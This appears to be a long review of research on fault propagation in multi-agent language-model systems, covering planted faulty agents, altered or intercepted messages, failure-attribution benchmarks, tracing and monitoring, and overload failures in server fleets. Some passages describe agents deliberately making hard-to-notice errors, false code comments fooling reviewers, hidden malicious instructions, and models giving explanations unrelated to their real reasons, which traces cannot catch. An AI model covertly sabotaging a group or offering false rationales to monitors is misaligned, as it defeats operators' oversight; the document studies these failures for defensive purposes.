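| 60% | 47.5 |
| 100% | 39.2 |

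The decline is gradual on average but varies between groups. From the first row to the last, the debating group fell from 62 to 54, while a three-agent chain fell from 76 to 41.

Errors did less damage when they were easy to see. With planted syntax errors, the three-agent chain still scored 75.6, because it runs its code through a compiler. Errors in meaning, which no compiler detects, lowered its score to 40.9. In three groups, the score rose when the share of wrong lines in a corrupted message went from 40 to 60 per cent, because the message was so bad that other agents asked for corrections. Sometimes an obvious planted error led the group to fix an older bug as well.

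The agents also trusted descriptions of the code more than the code itself. In one test, a group found a bug in a program. When a comment beside the same bug claimed that someone had fixed it, the group accepted the program. The false comment misled all six groups.

### Whether the ranking holds

Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. They repeated the test with Llama 3.1, and the hierarchical groups again lost the least. With rewritten instructions, hierarchical groups lost 9 points, flat groups 38 and chains 62. With intercepted messages, flat groups lost the most at 40 points, compared with 35 for chains and 21 for hierarchical groups.

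The 2026 experiment by Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models on 100 longer tasks, such as repairing software and using websites, and produced a very different ranking.

| Structure | Points lost with one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) | Runs that succeeded despite a faulty message (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.7 | 3.3% |
| Flat | 10.5 | 53.0% |
| Hierarchical | 5.5 | 3.2% |

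The two studies use "flat" and "hierarchical" differently. Zhou and colleagues' flat group is a chain (planner, worker, verifier, decision-maker) with one extra link that carries the worker's evidence directly to the decision-maker. In their hierarchical group, a supervisor hands the task to a single worker and gets the evidence back. The supervisor never sees a second version of the evidence, although access to a second version was the main advantage of the hierarchical groups in the earlier study.

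The design of the comparison also favours the flat group. Five of the six kinds of fault affected the message that carries the worker's evidence onward, which the extra link bypasses. The extra link raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when this message was lost, but the flat group did less than one point better than the others when the fault came before the worker had its evidence.

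The ranking by name therefore does not hold, but both experiments are consistent with the explanation that a group survives a bad message if the decision-maker also receives the information by a route the fault has not affected. An engineer can check for such a route on a diagram of the group, whatever the structure is called.

A second route works less well against incomplete messages that look complete. Every software-repair run that received such a message still failed, even with the extra link. Across all the faults, the extra link removed most of the visible failures but left the silent ones almost unchanged, at about 17 per cent of runs. Silent failures made up 19 per cent of all failures in the chain and 52 per cent in the flat group. An operator of the flat group would have far fewer failures to handle, but would get no immediate warning of about half of them.

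The size of these effects also depends on the strict definition of success. In some tasks, a run with the right final answer still counts as a failure if the required evidence for it did not arrive. The 3 per cent figure for chains might be higher if only the answer counted.

### How errors grow

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared structures without deliberately introducing faults. Researchers from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 260 combinations of model, structure and task, with the same tools and a matched computing budget.

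Their best-known result is that groups of independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while groups with a central orchestrator amplify them by a factor of 4.4. The independent agents never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. An orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

These two figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produce, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They do not mean that an independent group gets 17 times as many tasks wrong. Kim and colleagues also report that the groups' task error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. If a single agent fails 50 tasks out of 100, a group would fail roughly 55 to 65.

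The ratio depends heavily on the task. In financial analysis, agents can research different parts of a question in parallel. Centrally coordinated groups succeeded 63 per cent of the time and a single agent 35 per cent, and the groups' error rate was little more than half the single agent's. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time, centrally coordinated groups 28 per cent and independent groups 17 per cent. The coordinated groups wasted effort on artificial subtasks. One agent looked up a recipe that was available instantly and another checked an inventory that everyone could see, but the only necessary step was the third agent's, which was to craft the object.

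Errors can also spread because agents repeat them to one another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counted how many other agents adopted it. In chains, the statement advanced one agent at a time. In more densely connected groups, an agent may receive the statement from several neighbours, and each repetition is another chance to convince it. If one mention convinces an agent 30 per cent of the time, three independent mentions convince it about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). Whether extra links help or harm the group therefore depends on whether they carry independent evidence or copies of the same mistake.

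A short delay can grow into a longer one. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed a single message or model call by one second. In a simple two-agent group, this made the whole run about one second longer. In ChatDev, a group of agents that designs, writes and tests software, a delayed message added 59 seconds on average. The median was under 7 seconds, so a minority of very slow runs account for most of that average. Conversations between agents also vary in length from run to run, so the delay may not have caused all of the extra time.

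### Faulty leaders and faulty workers

Of these studies, only the one by Huang and colleagues makes both workers and leaders faulty. The table shows their scores for writing code.

| Group | No fault | Faulty worker | Faulty leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel (two agents) | 62.2 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| MetaGPT (five agents) | 50.0 | 26.8 | 22.0 |

The faulty leader did more damage both times, probably because a worker whose role is to follow instructions seldom questions them. But the gap in each group is only seven or eight of the test's 164 problems, which could be chance. A faulty worker halves the group's score, a much larger effect than this gap, so an operator who monitored only the leaders would miss a serious fault.

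The researchers also made two agents faulty at once in a group where a planner guides a solver and a critic, and tested the group on 50 maths questions. When the faults came from rewritten instructions, the group answered seven questions correctly with a faulty solver and critic, but only one with a faulty solver and planner. When the faults came from intercepted messages, it answered seven and six correctly, respectively. The planner seems to matter more than the critic, though the evidence is thin.

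Zhou and colleagues' results for lost messages support the same conclusion. In three of their five sets of tasks, no run succeeded if the worker never received its instructions, because it then produced no evidence to send by any route. Losing the worker's report did much less damage in the flat group, which had another copy. Administrative tasks were an exception, because the worker repeatedly consulted a website and could recover from earlier losses. In one sample of 110 runs that lost an observation, 74 of the 82 that received a later one succeeded, and all 28 that didn't receive one failed.

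### Models that make the same mistake

Most groups run every agent on one model, so a designer might hope to avoid shared mistakes by mixing models from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, examined whether more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so choosing better models throughout a group may make the group less diverse.

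When models tend to give the same wrong answer, voting hides more of their failures. Suppose that three models each answer 20 per cent of four-option questions wrongly, and that one model's error on a question doesn't make the others more likely to err on it. The majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If wrong answers match only by chance, the majority is wrong about 4 per cent of the time, and no two models agree about 6 per cent of the time. If wrong answers match 60 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 6 per cent of the time, and no two models agree about 4 per cent of the time. The group is right just as often, but it produces fewer votes without a majority, which are one of the few warnings an operator gets without extra monitoring.

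The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each model finds different questions hard. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, the common-cause limit on majority voting also applies.

Agents can also fail together because they receive the same bad information. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same faulty tasks with a different model, it rescued at most 4.5 per cent of the failed runs, because it was missing the same evidence. Adding the extra link rescued 19 to 27 per cent, so for this kind of fault a different source of information helps more than a different model.

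### Reviewers and challengers

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on the three-agent chain that writes code. The first, the "Inspector", is an additional agent that reads every message and corrects errors. The second, the "Challenger", is an extra instruction for each agent to question the work it receives.

| Remedy | No fault | Rewritten instructions | Intercepted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
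| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Combining the Challenger and the Inspector recovered 96 per cent of the loss from rewritten instructions and 93 per cent of that from intercepted messages. The Challenger alone achieved most of this recovery without an additional agent. The Inspector adds at least one model call for every message it reads, which could be expensive when agents exchange many messages.

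These gains are probably near the upper limit. The task was to write short functions that the same model can usually write correctly without help, so a careful reviewer could find the planted mistake. Reviewers have less basis for spotting mistakes in harder work.

Agents that challenge one another can also talk a group out of a correct answer. In a forecasting experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. When there was too little challenge, later agents in a chain turned flimsy evidence into a confident forecast without checking it. These are single cases, so they show that both failures occur, but not how often.

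*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) examined failed runs in which a weaker model could consult a stronger one. In software repair, when the weaker model did not itself decide when to get advice, ignoring the advice became a substantial new source of failure. Verification failures remained common with or without the adviser.

### Retries and fresh evidence

Zhou and colleagues combined resending lost messages with a check that discards duplicates, so that no action happens twice. In their main test of remedies, this raised success from 0 to 100 per cent both when messages were lost and when they were duplicated. It did little when messages were incomplete or altered, because the group had no sign that anything needed resending.

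To handle faulty messages, the experimenters had the group check each message for the required evidence and fetch the evidence again from its source if the check failed. Success rose from 56 to 100 per cent for incomplete messages, and from 50 to 100 per cent for messages that identified the wrong item. The two remedies fixed entirely separate sets of failures, so a group needs both. On harder tasks, fetching again raised success to 78 per cent, the same rate as with no fault.

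A chain that always fetched evidence a second time made about 13 web requests per healthy run, while one that did so only after a failed check made about 11, with no loss of success.

Fetching the evidence again works only if the new copy is clean. When the same fault also corrupted the new copy, the protected chain failed in all 18 runs. The flat group still succeeded in all 18 through its extra link, but it failed every time when the researchers corrupted that link too.

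The checks are useful even when the group would have succeeded without them. In one test, the unprotected flat group completed every task, but in 97 per cent of the runs at least one agent accepted wrong evidence. The checks prevented this without changing the success rate.

### Changing course and falling back

A group can also spend most of its budget after it has stopped making progress. Li and colleagues treated simple signs, such as a repeated search or a run of tool errors, as warnings. Of the 67 runs that produced no usable answer, 56 had triggered a warning. Those 56 runs used an average of 58 per cent of their tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) after the first warning.

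A small trial on ten questions tested a rule that, after a warning, the group had to vary its searches or open a source before answering. Eight of the ten runs produced a usable answer, compared with 53 of 86 without the rule. Only one of the two failed runs had raised a warning, so the trial is far too small to measure the savings. Stopping at the first warning would be a mistake, since some runs recover. In one such run, three attempts to run code failed, but the group had already found good evidence elsewhere and produced a well-supported answer.

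The most drastic remedy is to abandon the group and use a single agent. Huang and colleagues' scores suggest when this would pay off.

| Model | Healthy group | Healthy single agent | Group with one faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.8 | 48.0 | 43 to 44 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 60.5 | 50 to 57 |

A healthy single agent scores higher than the average group with a faulty member, so falling back to one agent limits the damage, although it scores about five points lower than a healthy group. The single agent must itself be healthy, since a faulty GPT-3.5 agent working alone scored only 22 to 32. The table also compares separate runs, whereas a group that switched partway through a task would first have to notice the fault, which is hard when failures are silent.

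For some work, a single agent is the better choice from the start. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Groups also need more turns than a single agent to finish a task. Independent agents need 58 per cent more, centrally coordinated agents need 285 per cent more, and centrally coordinated agents whose workers also talk to one another need 515 per cent more.

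### Short tasks and planted faults

The planted-fault experiments use small groups, usually two to five agents with one fault at a time. These numbers are too small to produce a true degradation curve, and the experiments don't show whether a route that protects four agents would protect a hundred.

Many of the tasks are also short. Writing one Python function leaves little time for agents' pictures of the world to diverge. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which these pictures overlapped by only 34 per cent after ten interactions, so errors in longer tasks may spread in ways that these tests do not capture.

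The planted faults may not resemble natural ones either. Huang and colleagues had a language model write errors on request and told the faulty agents to make their errors hard to notice. An ordinary agent doesn't try to hide its mistakes, but it may make them on the same questions that its reviewers find hard. Zhou and colleagues based their faults on known problems in communication networks, which is more realistic for lost messages than for mistakes in reasoning.

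The failures that Cemri and colleagues found most often include agents repeating finished work, not recognising when to stop, and acting against their own reasoning. None of the planted faults described here directly reproduces these failures, so the best-tested remedies are for other problems.

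## Experiments in tracing failures through groups of agents

When a group of language-model agents gives a wrong answer, the mistake may have happened many messages earlier, in an agent that reported success. To find it, an engineer needs records that follow the task from agent to agent, and then has to identify the step that went wrong. Existing tools record the task fairly well if developers instrument every agent, but identifying the faulty step is much harder for both people and software.

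### How a trace joins several agents

Seyedghorban and colleagues built llmmas-otel, the tool they used in their delay experiments, on OpenTelemetry's tracing standard. Their simplest test group has two agents, a planner and a coder. The planner calls a model once to write a short plan and sends it to the coder, which calls a model once to write the answer. The trace of this run has nine spans: one for the whole run, two for its phases (planning and coding), two for the agents' turns, two for the model calls, one for sending the plan and one for receiving it.

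The agents may run as separate programs, so the tool connects their spans by putting tracing context, which identifies the trace and the sending span, into the message. When the coder receives the message, the tool restores that context so that the coder's spans join the planner's trace. The tool also records the link between sending and receiving.

Each kind of span has a fixed set of attributes, so that an engineer can search and compare traces.

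| Span | Main attributes |
|---|---|
| Whole run | Run identifier |
| Phase | Name and position in the run |
| Agent's turn | Agent and turn number |
| Message sent or received | Sender, recipient, message identifier, channel, short preview, hash |
| Tool call | Tool and call identifier; optional preview and hash of the arguments |
| Model call | Provider, model and request identifier; optional preview and hash of the input |

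A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes. If a message's hash is different when it reaches the coder than when it left the planner, something altered the message on the way. The operator can detect this without storing the message, but cannot tell from the hashes what changed.

When the tool injects a fault, it marks the affected span with the type of fault and the rule that triggered it. The span keeps its usual place in the trace, so an engineer can compare a faulty run with a healthy one step by step. But agents may do the same task differently each time, so the fault may not explain every difference between two runs.

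Engineers can use one tool to read another's traces only if both use the same names for what they record. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are an attempt to standardise these names. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers who follow the conventions record a separate span each time an agent starts work, calls a model or uses a tool, and report token use and duration as metrics. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, warns that the same name can still have different meanings in different tools. For example, one tool might count each model call as a step, while another might count a whole subtask.

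### What separate logs lose

Siddharth and colleagues at IBM have a system of six agents with no shared trace. An engineer describes a dashboard in words, and the agents find the data and draw the charts. Five of the agents record their model and tool calls, each in its own log. An engineer can use these logs to measure how long each agent took and how many calls it made, but to follow one request through the group, the engineer has to join the logs of all the agents that handled it. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing the trace context in the messages between agents would let engineers follow a request directly.

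Suppose two engineers ask for similar cost charts within a few seconds of each other. The data-fetching agent's log then contains two similar queries, and their timing and wording are the only clues to which request each belongs to. Anyone tracing a failure who matches them wrongly will investigate the wrong query.

The sixth agent, the only one that does not record its calls, writes schemas, which describe the data each source holds. In the paper's example of a cost analysis, it acts straight after the orchestrator splits up the task. Other agents then map the schemas to one another, write queries and draw charts. If the sixth agent got a schema wrong, the first recorded sign of trouble would be in another agent's log, so recording five of the six agents may still miss the start of a failure.

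### A weak search result and a biased answer

Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI* describes a failure that would have looked normal in every individual log. A developer built a group of three agents to answer questions such as whether a company should rewrite its software in another programming language. An Advocate researches the case for the change while a Skeptic researches the case against it. A Synthesizer then reads their two briefs, without seeing the research behind them, and writes a balanced analysis.

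The analyses kept favoring the Advocate's side, although no step raised an error. Each of the Advocate's searches returned three or four solid pieces of evidence. The Skeptic's search terms matched the available material less well, so it got back a single generic result and wrote a thin brief from it. The Synthesizer then gave more weight to the better-sourced argument, as a careful human reader might have done.

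The table shows what an operator could learn from each kind of record. (This group has no orchestrator agent, so the first row refers to the program that starts the three agents.)

| Record | What it contains | What the operator could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's log | Three agents started and finished without errors | The run was healthy |
| Advocate's log | Several good search results and a well-sourced brief | The Advocate worked well |
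| Skeptic's log | One generic search result and a brief based on it | Perhaps little evidence exists |
| Synthesizer's log | Two briefs of unequal quality and an answer favouring the better one | The Synthesizer weighed its inputs sensibly |
| Joined trace with full content | All of the above, in order and linked | The Skeptic's search was much weaker than the Advocate's, and this tilted the answer |

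The Skeptic's log contains the cause, but the Skeptic's result looks suspicious only when compared with the Advocate's. An operator who watched only the orchestrator would have had no reason to investigate.

A joined trace also needs to include tool outputs. The main attributes in llmmas-otel cover a tool call's inputs but not its outputs, so they would record the Skeptic's search terms but not the single poor result. The operator would have to infer the problem from the preview of the Skeptic's brief.

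Sentry sells monitoring software, and this is one anecdote about a demonstration project. The mechanism is plausible, though, and the developer's account of the repair does little to promote the product. Even with a full trace, the developer found the fault only by clicking through it and reading the tool outputs at each step. A trace of a hundred steps would take far longer to read, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

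### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, which is built from 184 failed runs by 127 groups of agents. An algorithm assembled all the groups except Magentic-One, making one for each task, and their logs have at most ten steps. Engineers designed Magentic-One by hand, and its 58 logs have up to 130 steps.

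Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one, assuming that the earlier steps stay the same and the later steps adjust to the correction. If a run has several such steps, they choose the earliest.

Three experts spent 84 hours finding these steps, or about 27 minutes per log. Each was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their own annotations, which they settled by discussion.

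The researchers then had GPT-4o examine the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly picking which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results of tests where GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task and tests where it was not.

| Method | Right agent, generated groups | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated groups | Right step, Magentic-One |
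|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Whole log at once | 53% | 54% | 13% | 4% |
| One step at a time | 31% | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| Halving the log | 37% | 44% | 20% | 7% |

The paper's best-known figures are 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the step, but no single method achieved both. The figure for steps is only slightly above random guessing, which averages 11.6 per cent across the two sets.

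Reading the whole log helps a model identify the agent that caused the failure, probably because it can compare all the agents' behaviour. But models often miss details in long texts, which makes the exact step hard to find. On the longest logs, those with more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

Failures are easier to trace when the correct answer to the task is known. On the generated groups, reading one step at a time found the right step in 25.5 per cent of runs with the answer. Without it, the figure fell to 15.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Operators of a live system usually don't have the answer, unlike developers testing on known problems.

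The verdicts were more useful in bulk. Across all the Magentic-One logs, every method blamed the web-browsing agent most often, and so did the experts. An engineer could therefore learn which agent to improve first, even though many of the individual verdicts were wrong. That agent is a worker, so an operator who recorded only Magentic-One's orchestrator would have missed the most common source of failure. (The web-browsing agent may also have done most of the work, which would give it more chances to fail.)

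### Better methods and easier faults

Later methods do considerably better on the same logs. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should go. At this stage the model sees the task, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between, so that the agents' flawed reasoning does not influence it. The method then marks the steps that depart from this description and works out how they depend on one another. It discards steps that merely build on an earlier mistake, as well as mistakes that another agent corrected or whose results no agent used. For each of up to three remaining steps, the model judges whether correcting it would have made the run succeed. Finally, the method compares the chosen step with its neighbours, in case the choice was plausible but wrong.

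The best versions named the right agent in 68 per cent of runs by generated groups and 73 per cent of Magentic-One runs. The figures for naming the right step were 46 and 29 per cent. Rafi and colleagues tried three language models, and the best results for the two sets came from different ones, so an engineer who had to choose a model in advance should expect slightly lower accuracy.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler method that needs no language model to read the log. It represents each step by the words and letter sequences in it. In training, it compares the step that annotators blamed with the other steps of the same run and learns which features distinguish them. Given a new log, it scores every step and selects the highest-scoring one as responsible for the failure, which takes about 9 milliseconds in total.

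| Method | Failures tested | Right step | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafi and colleagues | 126 natural, generated groups | 46.0% | 19.1% |
| Rafi and colleagues | 58 natural, Magentic-One | 29.1% | 4.2% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 planted, eight agent frameworks | 88.5% | 31.1% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 natural, three agent systems | 27.1% | 8.7% |

The same method finds almost nine in ten planted errors but just over a quarter of natural ones. Training data explains part of this gap, since the planted set is nearly thirty times as large. But planted errors also seem easier to find for reasons that have little to do with understanding the run.

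For one thing, about half of them are in the last step of the log, compared with 2 per cent of the natural errors. When Duan and colleagues tested the method on agent frameworks that it had not seen in training, it found 49.0 per cent of the planted errors. Always blaming the last step would have found 49.4 per cent. (If each framework counts equally, whatever its number of runs, the method does better, at 55 per cent.)

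The method still found 87 per cent of the planted errors after the researchers masked the content words in the logs and withheld the task. Without that information, it should have struggled to spot mistakes in the agents' reasoning, so it may have learned to recognise the form that planted errors take. High scores on planted errors are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a real failure.

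Identifying the kind of error as well as the agent is harder still. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *VerifyMAS* that some errors, such as two agents working from inconsistent assumptions, can't be seen in any one agent's log. Their method therefore starts with the error. A model judges whether the full log supports, contradicts or leaves open a statement such as "an agent deviated from the specified task requirements", and it looks for the agent responsible only if the log supports the statement.

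Qiao and colleagues measure success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls if a method misses faults or reports false ones. With GPT-4.1 on a large set of planted errors, the method raised the score for identifying the kind of error from 21 to 28. But it sometimes lowered the score for identifying the agent at fault, which fell from 56 to 43 with Gemini 2.5 Flash on Who&When. When both the agent and the kind of error had to be right, no version scored above 8 on Who&When.

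### When a failure has several causes

Some of the apparent mistakes in these tests may be reasonable answers that differ from the annotators' choice. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for assuming that each failure has a single cause, and proposes one that accepts several explanations of the same failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for individual steps as costly and often ambiguous.

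For example, better search terms for the Skeptic would have prevented the biased analysis. Telling the Skeptic to search again after a single poor result, or telling the Synthesizer to check whether both briefs had comparable evidence, might also have prevented it. Under the Who&When definition, the Skeptic's search is to blame because it came first. An engineer might still prefer to change the Synthesizer, since that would also protect against a weak brief from the Advocate.

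Other failures may have no decisive step. Wang and colleagues point out that a bad division of work among agents often involves no single faulty agent. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a failure has only a few decisive steps, and may be less precise when several errors interact.

A short list of suspected steps may be enough for practical debugging. One version of Rafi and colleagues' method came within five steps of the annotated error in 53 per cent of Magentic-One runs, though it identified the exact step in only 26 per cent. GPT-4o had already come within five steps in 43 per cent by reading the whole log at once, so the newer method's advantage is smaller by this measure. On 126 short logs from Who&When, Duan and colleagues' method ranked the annotated step first in 37 per cent of cases and among the top three in 78 per cent. An engineer with that list would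 usually have to read three steps instead of about nine.

### Warnings while a run is in progress

Failure attribution starts from a run that is known to have failed, but the operator of a live group first needs a warning, preferably while there is still time to act. Ordinary monitoring software looks for unusual patterns in logs. Wang and colleagues consider this inadequate for failures such as an orchestrator inventing a faulty plan, because the log of such a run can look normal. *LumiMAS*, which Seyedghorban and colleagues cite, is an attempt to monitor groups of agents in real time. It is meant to detect problems such as malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input, corrupted memory, and false statements that spread from agent to agent.

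Li and colleagues describe their 165 runs in enough detail to calculate how well simple warnings, such as one for a repeated search, perform. The counts below follow from their totals for each difficulty level.

| | No usable answer | Usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one warning | 56 | 27 |
| No warning | 11 | 71 |

The warnings occurred in 84 per cent of the runs that ended without a usable answer and in 28 per cent of the runs that produced one. In failed runs, the first warning came on average before the halfway point, measured in tokens. These results are probably more realistic than those for the monitor that Wang and colleagues tested, which caught every planted fault with no false alarms.

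Most operators would see a larger share of false warnings, because their groups would fail less often than the ones in this test, where 41 per cent of runs failed. If a more reliable group failed in only 5 per cent of runs, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 1,000 runs would produce about 42 true warnings from the 50 failures and about 262 false ones from the 950 successes. Only about one warning in seven would be correct. At that rate, a minor intervention such as telling the agents to vary their search could still be worthwhile, but stopping the run or asking a person to look at it probably would not.

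An answer also counted as "usable" if the orchestrator accepted it, and Li and colleagues' model-based grader rejected most of the accepted answers it checked. Some of the 27 apparent false alarms may therefore have been justified, and many of the 71 quiet runs probably ended in wrong answers. In one accepted run, the group searched for a restaurant, opened the same shop's product page twice and then gave an answer that had almost nothing in common with the evidence, although no tool had failed.

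To detect such cases, Li and colleagues compare each sentence of the answer with the passages the group collected. A sentence counts as supported if its cosine similarity to at least one passage is 0.65 or higher, and the support score is the share of supported sentences. The score correlates with producing a usable answer (r = 0.59), but much of this correlation is automatic because runs without an answer have no sentences to support.

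The score also fails on the hardest questions, where it averaged 0.000 even though 14 of the 26 runs produced usable answers and the grader accepted 2 of the 10 it checked. Used as a warning, it would have flagged nearly every answer, including the correct ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that similarity can miss logical support and numerical correctness. A number calculated correctly from the evidence may not resemble any passage in it.

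### What a trace leaves out

A message that passes through instrumented code carries its tracing context. Agents can also influence each other in ways that carry no context, and the simplest case is a shared file. Suppose one agent writes a specification to a file, a second edits it, and a third reads the edited version and builds the wrong thing. The trace contains a span for each write and read, but no links between the spans, because the agents exchanged no messages.

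An operator can reconstruct the link if the spans record the file's name and contents each time an agent uses it. If they record only the name, the operator knows that the third agent read the file but not which version. If the second agent belongs to another team and nobody instrumented it, the operator can see that the file changed but not which agent changed it.

The survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues describes a partial remedy, which is to record activity at the boundaries of the system as well as inside the agents. A recorder on the file store or network gateway logs every request that passes through it, whichever program sent it. It requires no changes to the agents, so it also covers agents that nobody has instrumented. But it has no access to an agent's internal plans, and it misses requests that bypass it. An operator therefore has to know all the routes by which agents can reach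 each other, or block the unrecorded ones.

Traces also often omit permissions. A trace may record that an agent deleted a customer's file but not whether it was allowed to. The survey treats permissions as a separate item to log because an agent's identity does not establish what it had authority to do.

An agent's reasons for acting are the hardest thing to record. Logs capture reasoning only where the agent writes it out, for instance as a plan or a stated reason. A model can produce a sensible explanation that had little to do with its choice, and the trace will store it like any other text. Some mismatches are detectable, and Rafi and colleagues look for agents whose stated intention, action and result do not fit together, such as an agent that announces one tool and calls another. But if an explanation fits the action without being the real reason for it, nothing in the trace will contradict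 it.

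## Failures of deployed services and vehicle fleets

The experiments described so far ran for minutes or hours, whereas large computing services have run for decades on thousands of servers that take on work, drop out and rejoin automatically. These services provide the longest operating record of automated groups, and the companies that run them publish accounts of their worst failures. Robotaxi fleets have a much shorter history, but some of their stoppages look a lot like failures that server engineers already knew.

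### Four protections and how they backfire

Load shedding keeps a server from crashing by refusing some of its work. Typically the server returns an error immediately once it has more than a set number of requests in progress. Letting requests queue instead often wastes work. In an example from Google, a server handles a request in 100 milliseconds, and its queue holds ten requests for every one in progress. When the queue is full, a request takes 1.1 seconds, almost all of it spent waiting. If the wait reaches ten seconds, the user has probably reloaded the page, so the server is processing a request that nobody needs any more.

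Load shedding backfires when clients retry refused requests. Google's engineers give the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It refuses 100, which clients resend a second later along with the next 10,100. It then refuses 200, then 300, and a shrinking share of its work is useful. If refusing requests takes much computing time, the server can crash, and its load moves to other servers.

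Retry limits are meant to stop that growth. A client can cap its attempts per request, wait longer after each failure, and add a random delay so that thousands of clients don't all return at once. A cap per request can still allow many attempts, because the layers of a service multiply each other's retries. If three layers each try four times, one click can produce 64 attempts at the bottom. Google therefore suggests a budget for the whole process, such as 60 retries a minute, after which failed requests are not retried, even though some would have succeeded on another try.

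A circuit breaker goes further and stops calls to a failing service. The caller counts the service's failures and, above some threshold, sends it nothing for a while. It then lets a trial request through and resumes normal calls if that succeeds. This gives the service time to recover and keeps waiting requests from piling up in the caller. But if only one of a database's ten sections has failed, a breaker that counts errors for the whole database may also cut off the nine that work.

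A failing service can return a lower-quality answer instead of none. A search service, for example, can search only the data it holds in memory. In *Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, Amazon Web Services suggests serving reads from copies of a database and queuing new writes until the main database returns. The database must then process the queued writes, so it may face a burst of work just as it recovers. Google's engineers warn that a complicated degraded mode can switch on when nobody wants it. If all servers read one central setting to control the mode, a bad value can make them fail together.

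### How an overload outlives its cause

In a metastable failure, a brief disturbance pushes a service into an overload that continues after the disturbance ends. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) used this term to group a range of outages that engineers had treated as unrelated.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows the mechanism in a small simulated service. The server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Its queue holds up to 150 requests. A client that gets no answer within five seconds tries again, up to five times. For ten minutes, the load rises to 15 requests a second.

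1. Requests arrive faster than the server can handle them, and the queue fills within about half a minute.
2. A request that joins the back of a full queue waits about 15 seconds. The client gives up after five and sends another copy.
3. The surge ends, and new requests fall back to 5 a second. But each can lead to six attempts, so up to 30 requests a second reach a server that can handle 10.
4. The server works at full speed on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. The queue stays full, so new requests time out as well.

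The simulated service had still not recovered half an hour after the surge. It did recover when the researchers cut the queue to 35 places, because the longest wait was then about three and a half seconds and clients were still there when the answer arrived. Shortening the queue is a form of load shedding, since it makes the server refuse more requests during the surge.

Isaacs and colleagues also calculated that the service most likely gets stuck with more than about 40 requests queued and 30 waiting to retry, and most likely recovers below that. Operators therefore need to see how many requests are queued and how many are waiting to retry. The error rate is less useful because requests fail during the surge whether or not the service later recovers.

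According to *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), a service is entirely safe when its normal load is below its normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load or shrink the capacity. With five retries, each request can be attempted six times, so that factor is at least 6 and the simulated service is safe only below about 1.7 requests a second. At 5 a second it is vulnerable, meaning that it works normally until a large and long enough disturbance occurs. The safe limit would rise to about 3.3 with two retries, while no load would be safe with unlimited retries.

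Most operators run in the vulnerable range on purpose because it is much cheaper. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handles 90 per cent of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can carry. Its answers then time out, so nothing refills the cache.

### Counts from public outages

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports, and added one at Twitter that they could study from inside the company. The 22 cases come from 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the decade before the survey were metastable failures.

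Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Around 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration or an undetected bug. Around 35 per cent of the incidents involved a load spike, and many incidents had more than one trigger. Engineers used load shedding to recover in over 55 per cent of cases. Outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest, at IBM, lasted more than three days.

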